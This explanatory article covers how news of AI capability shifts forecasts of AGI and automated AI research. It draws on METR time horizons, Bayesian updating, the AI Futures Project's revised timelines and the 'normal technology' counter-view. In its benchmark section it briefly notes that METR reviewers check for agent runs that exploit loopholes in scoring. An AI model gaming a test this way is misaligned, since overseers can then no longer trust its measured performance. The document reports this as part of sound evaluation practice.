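# How news of AI progress changes expectations about the future of AI, and why different groups react differently

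## How news about AI capabilities enters a forecast

When a company releases a stronger artificial intelligence (AI) model or a research group publishes a test result, forecasters, investors, legislators and ordinary readers revise what they expect from AI in the future, by different amounts and sometimes not at all. These revisions can be large. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts without betting, has a forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The central forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for "high-level machine intelligence" moved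 from 2060 to 2047.

"Capability news" here means public information about what AI systems can do. How much a piece of news should change a forecast depends on how well it measures those capabilities and on what the forecaster already expected.

### Who produces the news

Most capability news begins with the company that built the model, which publishes scores on release day from tests it chose itself. Releases now come so close together that none stays news for long. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model. Sarma and colleagues recount that each briefly held top positions before the next one overtook it.

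Independent evaluators work more slowly. They include the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), the research group Epoch AI and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it measures new models, one evaluation typically takes at least a week or two. The first results for a new model therefore usually come from its maker. METR also skips some models. In May 2026 it had no measurement for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it asks readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the strongest systems.

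A solved problem is a different sort of news, because people already know from their own attempts that the problem is hard and don't need an evaluator to explain it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions among the main developments of the preceding year. But a handful of problems is a small sample, and the same report describes leading systems that still fail at counting the objects in a picture.

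Most people learn about AI progress through the press. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) treated an update to a METR graph as a major event that had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". Details can get distorted in the retelling. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) retold an *MIT Technology Review* article, including its warning that people often misread the graph, but gave the original graph a doubling time of four months, when METR's original headline estimate was seven. Sometimes the event itself turns out to be less significant than it first seemed. In January 2026, a social network populated by more than a million AI agents caught the public's attention, but security researchers then revealed that people had directed much of the activity.

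### Benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which AI models receive scores. Because the tasks stay the same, the order of two scores is usually informative, but the size of the gap between them is much less so. A rise from 60% to 80% may require a smaller advance than a rise from 80% to 85%, and a score near 100% shows only that the test has become too easy. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach that point within two years of release. Test questions also leak into training data, so a model can score well on problems it has effectively seen before.

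Progress on one kind of task also doesn't reliably carry over to others. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics. These subjects are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers, and Epoch cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without such a check.

METR's time horizon replaces the percentage with a more familiar unit, hours of skilled human work. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times is the length of the task, and where too few people succeeded METR falls back on estimates. It then gives an AI agent (a model with tools, working through many steps by itself) six tries at each of more than a hundred tasks, and reviewers look for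 runs in which the agent exploited a loophole in the scoring. A logistic curve summarises the results:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the curve equals 0.5. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve equals 0.8.

Estimates of how long a task AI can complete depend heavily on the success rate required. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at nearly five hours. A few months after the model's November 2025 release, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. Readers who saw only one of these figures would judge the same generation of models quite differently depending on which one they saw.

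METR spends much of its page correcting misreadings of the horizon. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, so the horizon is not how long an agent can run alone. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times come from people who are new to the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers.

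Time horizons can be much shorter outside software. In notes on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, and a horizon of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at making coffee in the real world.

The same notes give error bars of roughly a factor of two in each direction, and wider ones for models near the top of the test's range. The trend is more certain than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while one plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend is less affected because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every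 horizon is too long by that factor, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's doesn't change.

### Timelines and the meaning of AGI

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. People usually give their timeline as a median, the date they think is equally likely to be too early or too late. A group's median is the middle answer among its members. A single date can hide a lot of uncertainty. In late October 2025, for example, Metaculus gave a median of June 2033 for the first "general AI system", with a range from October 2028 to June 2045 (shown on the page of a related question by Anthony, 2020).

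The milestone also needs a definition, and AGI has many. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. The paper also says that the lack of an agreed measure still makes it hard to tell how close AGI is. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the abilities of a well-educated adult as the standard and scores models in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

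In October 2025, the median forecast on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) was October 2033. To count as general AI, a system must meet a list of criteria, including passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. Manifold's prediction market of the same name uses the same criteria. A separate Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI had a median of August 2027, about six years earlier.

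The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, the US public and superforecasters, who were among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting tournaments. Panel members forecast the year in which more than half of them will agree that an AI system meets a demanding standard. The system must be on sale, cost no more than a set amount to run, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert forecast of 2050.

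*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written in November 2026 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep the automated ones than employ the best researchers in the world without any AI. The 23 years between this date and 2050 don't measure how much the two forecasts disagree, because the 2027 date concerns research inside a single company, while the 2050 date concerns every desk job in the economy, at a limited price and with a majority of a panel persuaded. Somebody could hold both views, though probably few people do.

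Forecasts can differ widely because of wording alone. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some forecasts include no definition at all. Lee (2026), in the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what would count, so nobody can grade the prediction a year later. But Sarma and colleagues found that even people with similar training who look at the same data and mean the same thing by AGI often reach very different conclusions.

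### Bayesian updating

Probability theory has a standard account of how evidence should change a belief. A forecaster starts with a prior, the probability that she gives a hypothesis before the news arrives. She then asks how probable the news was if the hypothesis is true, and how probable it was if the hypothesis is false. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. In the version of Bayes' theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, the ratio does all the work:

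new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A result changes a forecast only if it was more likely in one possible world than in another. If it was equally likely in both, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast stays the same, however impressive the news. Surprise in the everyday sense is therefore a poor guide to how much a forecast should change.

An invented example shows the size of the effects. Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 20 hours and a forecaster wants to know when some model will reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is a factor of eight, or three doublings. She considers two hypotheses:

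- Under a fast trend the horizon doubles every 4 months, and the wait is 12 months. She gives this a prior of 30%.
- Under a slow trend it doubles every 7 months, and the wait is 21 months. She gives this 70%.

Her mean forecast is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 21 = 18.3 months. Both speeds are close to real estimates. METR's old estimate of the doubling time was seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the group's 2026 revision, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

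When a new model comes out, the forecaster thinks a strong result has a probability of 0.6 under the fast trend and 0.2 under the slow one. There is still a fair chance of a strong result under the slow trend because measurement is rough, and an error of a factor of two looks the same as one extra doubling, which takes seven months on the slow trend.

If the result is strong, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3. Her odds on the fast trend rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of 56%, and her mean wait falls to 15.9 months. If the result is weak, the ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Her odds fall to 3:14, a probability of about 18%, and her mean wait rises to 19.4 months.

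A result that everybody expected changes a forecast only a little, but its absence can change the forecast more. Suppose the next model has a 0.95 probability of narrowly beating the current record under the fast trend and a 0.90 probability under the slow one. If it beats the record, the probability of the fast trend rises from 30% to 31% and the mean wait shortens by about three days. If it fails, the ratio is 0.05/0.10 and the forecast moves as far as it does after the weak result above.

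The source of the news affects the same two probabilities. A company that publishes its best scores and withholds the rest will have good scores to show under either trend, so the ratio is closer to 1 than the headline suggests. Leaked test questions have a similar effect. Forecasters can also count the same news more than once. The release, the company's own score, the evaluator's report and the newspaper story may all concern one model, and a forecaster who applied a ratio of 3 three times would give the fast trend a 92% probability when the evidence supports 56%.

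### Why expected updates average to zero

Before the result arrives, the forecaster can work out how likely each outcome is. A strong result has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32, which leaves 0.68 for a weak one. Weight the two possible new forecasts by these chances and the old one comes back:

0.32 × 15.9 + 0.68 × 19.4 = 18.3 months

A forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. If she expected the next release to shorten her timeline on average, she would already have grounds to shorten it today. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) cites a literature on this point that goes back to the 1970s.

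The rule allows a revision in one direction to be more likely than a revision in the other. In the example, she has a 68% chance of moving her forecast 1.1 months later, which balances a smaller chance of moving it 2.4 months earlier. A run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove a mistake either, since several surprises can occur in a row. But under the rule, someone who gives the fast trend a 30% probability cannot also think it more likely than not that she will later give it 60% or more, because the average of her possible later probabilities would then exceed 30% even if all the others were zero.

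The rule covers probabilities and means but not medians, and published timelines are mostly medians. In the example, the slow trend starts with a 70% probability, so the median wait is 21 months. A strong result raises the probability of the fast trend above one half, and the median drops to 12 months. A weak result leaves it at 21. Her median can therefore only move earlier or stay the same, even though she has made no error. Real forecasts spread probability over many dates and seldom jump like this, but anyone who tests forecasters by the drift of their medians has to allow for drift that doesn't come from error.

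### Why two people can react differently to one result

Give the same strong result, with the same likelihood ratio of 3, to four people who began with different priors:

| Fast trend, before | Fast trend, after | Mean wait, before | Mean wait, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 20.6 months | 19.8 months | −0.8 |
| 30% | 56% | 18.3 months | 15.9 months | −2.4 |
| 70% | 88% | 14.7 months | 13.1 months | −1.6 |
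| 95% | 98% | 12.5 months | 12.2 months | −0.3 |

The committed believer and the committed doubter both apply the rule correctly and still hardly change their forecasts, so an onlooker might wrongly accuse either of ignoring the news. People who were unsure change their forecasts the most.

Each side can also reasonably expect news, such as the next release, to move the other towards its own view. The economics paper *Information Validates the Prior* proves, under certain conditions, that if Anne and Bob start from different priors, Anne expects more informative evidence to bring Bob's average estimate closer to hers. If Anne gives the fast trend in the example a 30% probability and Bob gives it 70%, Anne should expect the result to lower Bob's probability to 65% on average, and Bob should expect it to raise Anne's to 36% on average.

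They may also disagree about the likelihoods. A person who suspects that companies tune their models to this test might think a strong result equally likely under either trend. Her likelihood ratio is then 1, so the result does not change her forecast. More news of the same kind will not change it either, though a test on fresh tasks might.

The two may also be forecasting different things. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that developed it, from its use in ordinary products and from measurable effects on work or security. They note that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour before 2045 may both be right. Suppose a colleague of the forecaster in the example accepts all her numbers but wants to know when half the firms in his industry will hand month-long tasks to AI,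 which he expects to happen ten years after a model can first do them. The strong result moves his mean from 138.3 months to 135.9, a change of less than 2%.

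## The view that capability trends should set expectations

Trend forecasters measure how fast AI capabilities have grown, project that growth forward and revise the projection when new measurements arrive. The best-known group to work this way is the AI Futures Project, which includes Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group forecasts when AI will be able to take over AI research inside the companies that build it. Its forecasts therefore depend little on how slowly technology spreads through ordinary firms, and news about capabilities can change them substantially.

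### The case for extrapolation

Extrapolating a trend requires a quantity that has grown steadily and no strong reason to expect the growth to stop at a particular point, but it doesn't require a theory of how AI systems work. METR fitted several curves to the time horizons of models released between 2019 and early 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A curve that levels off is a poor choice because, while only its rising half is visible, small changes in the data greatly change the estimate of its ceiling. Growth may still slow, but the measurements so far don't show when.

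Trends also produce forecasts that people can check within a year. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a best 50% time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged that forecast much too low, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released ten weeks earlier. The new estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she did not take the exact figure literally.

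The argument for revising a forecast is often that, when a milestone is many doublings away, a small change in the estimated pace can move its date by years in either direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) lowered his expectations of very fast progress when GPT-5 arrived without a large jump.

### The milestones and the model

The AI Futures Project's milestones include the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher passes a similar test for all of AI research, including deciding what to try next. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

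The group's current model, from December 2025, forecasts these milestones using "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the original version, the forecasters start with the measured time horizon and its doubling time, choose the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and estimate how much effective compute that requires. The model then simulates how quickly a leading company will reach that amount. In the simulation, AI does more of the research as it improves, which speeds up the growth of effective compute and brings better AI sooner. Once coding is automated, the main limit on progress is "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

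Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. They added that people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards, and that different answers lead to vastly different forecast dates.

In August 2026 they therefore added a method that starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

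months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Together they imply a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, until May 2028.

The date given by the formula depends far more on the estimate of today's uplift than on the requirement. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, which would bring the Automated Coder forward to September 2027. A METR study of programmers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and even 1.2 would push the date back to May 2029. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part and risk working without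 it.

Another method uses AI companies' revenue in place of coding uplift. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. This agreement is limited evidence because each method only sets the level of effective compute that the milestone requires. The same simulation then calculates when that level is reached, so an error in the simulation would affect all three dates.

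### The revisions from April 2025 to August 2026

The group became widely known through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development during 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. According to *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, the team kept the original year because he still thought it the most likely one and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians as late as the early 2030s. Readers who took the year in the title as a median forecast would have seen later revisions as a bigger retreat than they were.

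The December 2025 model forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did. AI progress hadn't been disappointing enough to explain such a large shift. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes a significant part of it to the assumption of a smaller AI speedup to research in the years before AI could fully automate coding.

In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) bases these changes on both news and judgement. Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend in time horizons. METR (2026) had also enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, and the trend on the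 new set was steeper. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how much each change contributed. Suppose that the 80% time horizon starts at one hour and grows at a constant rate, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, the horizon reaches three years after 69 months. With a doubling time of four months, it reaches one year after 44 months. About two thirds or more of that 25-month difference comes from the faster doubling, and the rest comes from the lower requirement. The group's model gives earlier dates because it lets growth speed up. The faster doubling was only partly news, since it also reflected METR's new tasks and the authors' second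 look at old data.

The AI Futures Project also counted opinion as evidence. Some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research sooner than the group did, and were saying so in private as well as in public. The group reasoned that if nobody at these companies expected an Automated Coder before 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do expect it must count a little in its favour. This argument applies the rule that expected updates average to zero to other people's forecasts.

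The August update changed the model more than the forecasts. Besides the new uplift and revenue methods, Lifland and colleagues accounted for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm, which made very sudden acceleration less likely. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to November 2027, Halstead's stood at January 2029 and Lifland's moved to January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. The group described their timelines as only slightly shorter and said they were somewhat more confident in them.

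### METR's findings in November 2026

On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked inside the company for more than eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work.

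METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence relies mainly on an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. A METR chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows this score rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. METR estimated the ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

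METR also estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It judged that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, and that causes other than AI had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

On 20 November METR followed with new measurements of public models. Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Because the tasks had changed, the 27-hour figure is not directly comparable with METR's earlier ones. On coding and optimisation, the best models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Results were weaker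 where success depended on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How a twofold speed-up became a forecast of 2027

The AI Futures Project published a new forecast on 10 November, five days after METR's study of Anthropic, and warned that the modelling might contain errors because it was done quickly. The group first estimated how much AI alone had sped up progress, because that is what its model predicts, and put the figure at 1.7 times the old rate. METR's numbers give the same result. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate from 1 to about 1.7.

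Their August model had made this look very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. They now estimated that reality was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. In August they had estimated that progress was moving at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

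A factor of 1.7 is more significant than it may sound, because it describes overall progress, which is much harder to speed up than the work of individual researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, using the example of doubling overall progress. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms, and AI research mostly improves the algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the growth and compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. She works at METR but took no part in its study and did not see the unredacted version.

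Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute doesn't change, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the pace takes more help every month. Cotra's final estimate is a speed-up of perhaps ten times for each researcher, though Cotra calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

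Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
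| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration | During 2027 |
| August model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed more, since his August median for even the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone, had been January 2030. The authors also gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

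This revision came from news more clearly than any of the earlier ones. The forecasters named METR's study as the biggest single influence, and the last method in the table keeps the August model unchanged but discards the simulations that METR's estimate contradicts. The news was as much disclosure as new capability, because Anthropic had known part of it for months. Its public August risk report said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the company had plausibly passed that mark. After reading the private version, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

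### How much one evaluator's estimate can support

The November forecast depends heavily on a study that outsiders can check only in part. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the grounds for ruling out training compute. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. With an acceleration of 1.4 and the same 80% share for AI, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so that result would hardly have surprised him.

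Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the public part of the study is the weaker part of METR's case, and that other evidence already supported the same conclusion. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He thinks people who greatly revised their expectations after METR's study were right to do so, but should have done it months earlier. However, the agreement between Anthropic and METR is weaker support than it looks, because both relied on Anthropic's internal data.

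The economist's question about causes is harder to answer from the published material. Tadepalli (2026) at first endorsed METR's findings but later came to think that people were revising their expectations too fast, as he explains in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also use computing power to run experiments, and Tadepalli thinks this probably helped drive the acceleration. If he is right, AI's share is smaller than 80% and the group's 1.7 is too high. He also argues that METR's study covers only the automation of AI research. People who doubt that a Superhuman AI Researcher would soon lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field usually point to the difficulty of collecting data outside AI research, which the study doesn't address. This second argument weakens the case for Top-Expert-Dominating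 AI before 2028 but doesn't affect the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

Discarding simulations has its own weakness, because it treats 1.7 as an observed fact. Suppose METR was five times as likely to report what it did if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 than if it was smaller. Someone who fully trusted the August model would then raise her probability from 4% (odds of 1 to 24) to only about 17% (5 to 24). The forecasters moved much further because they stopped trusting the model, which is reasonable after a surprise of this size. But that also makes the February 2027 date hard to rely on, since it comes from a small and unusual group of the same model's simulations. Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the direction of the revision but not its full extent, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

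### Thresholds and real work

Even an accurate trend gives a date only if the forecaster knows what level it must reach. For the Automated Coder, the group addressed this problem by switching from time horizons to coding uplift. Changing the requirement from 20 to 32 had a small effect, which suggests that the switch partly worked. The level required for the Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to specify because research taste has no established scale. In the typical simulation that passed the November filter, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. But ten days after the forecast, METR's employees had not found a use for any evaluation designed by models. This was only one kind of research task, and METR tested public models, which are weaker than Anthropic's internal ones. Still, the result is some of the most direct evidence available on research taste, which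 the forecast depends on, and it counts against the faster dates.

Naam (2026) argues against using test tasks at all in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with data OpenAI and Google released on the use of AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long as either company's figure.

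A constant gap would matter less than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also double every 3.6 months, they reach any given length about a year and a half later than horizons on test tasks. But Naam reports that the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. If this continues, the delay will keep growing, and the trend on test tasks will be a poor guide to when AI can take over a company's research. Trend forecasters can reply that their November dates rely mainly on how fast Anthropic's models are improving, whatever the horizon on any one task. This only partly answers the objection, because METR's estimate of the improvement also comes largely from tasks with clear goals and checkable results.

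### What staff say about their own productivity

Several of the estimates this group relies on come from people at AI companies judging how much AI helps them, and people often judge this badly. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, while METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR suspected this was because its staff remembered earlier studies in which people had felt more productive than they were. When Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) replied that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company had framed the questions.

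Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the help they get from AI, but argue that a constant bias distorts the level of reported uplift more than its growth rate. Reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest model in the comparison, Mythos Preview, was unusually strong for its release date. Kokotajlo then used a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 2 where the staff had reported 4. These corrections are sensible, but they're judgements, and they can't rule out a bias that grows with enthusiasm for AI.

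Records of work don't depend on people's opinions, but they can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since AI makes code easier to produce. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models still imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

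### Why the authors think their model failed

Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the model's parameters and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion about which would have prevented the November 2026 surprise. Their leading candidates include changes to how the model treats AI that is close to being an Automated Coder. In December 2025, they had moved their dates back by several years, in significant part because they expected AI to speed up research only modestly before it could fully automate coding. METR's estimate, if correct, shows a large speed-up at that stage, so the November news undercut an assumption behind the biggest delay in the group's forecasts.

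## The view that economic and social change will lag behind capabilities

Someone can accept that AI will take over AI research in 2027 and still expect most offices, hospitals and courts to work in 2030 much as they do now. On this view, news of AI capabilities is good evidence about progress in laboratories but weak evidence about change in society, because society changes only after many slow human decisions. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean comparable to electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

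### From invention to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt a standard account of how technologies spread, which divides the process into four steps. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product. During adoption, people and firms decide to use the product and take time to learn to use it well. In the last step, adaptation, organisations change their procedures and structure to suit the technology, and governments change the law where necessary. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which are based on the essay, give an example of all four steps. Language models led to AI code editors, individuals began to build simple apps with these editors, and the eventual adaptation might be extremely personalised software.

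Most capability news concerns the first step, and the second does not follow automatically. A model that completes a task nine times out of ten may score well and still make a poor product if somebody has to check every result to find the failures. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors propose in a paper that reliability be measured separately from accuracy because it has lagged behind.

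Other limits slow the later steps. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that users change their habits slowly but predictably, while reforms that need many parties to act together are much less certain. They point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also argue that earlier software has already sped up many of the tasks AI is good at, so these tasks seldom hold an organisation back.

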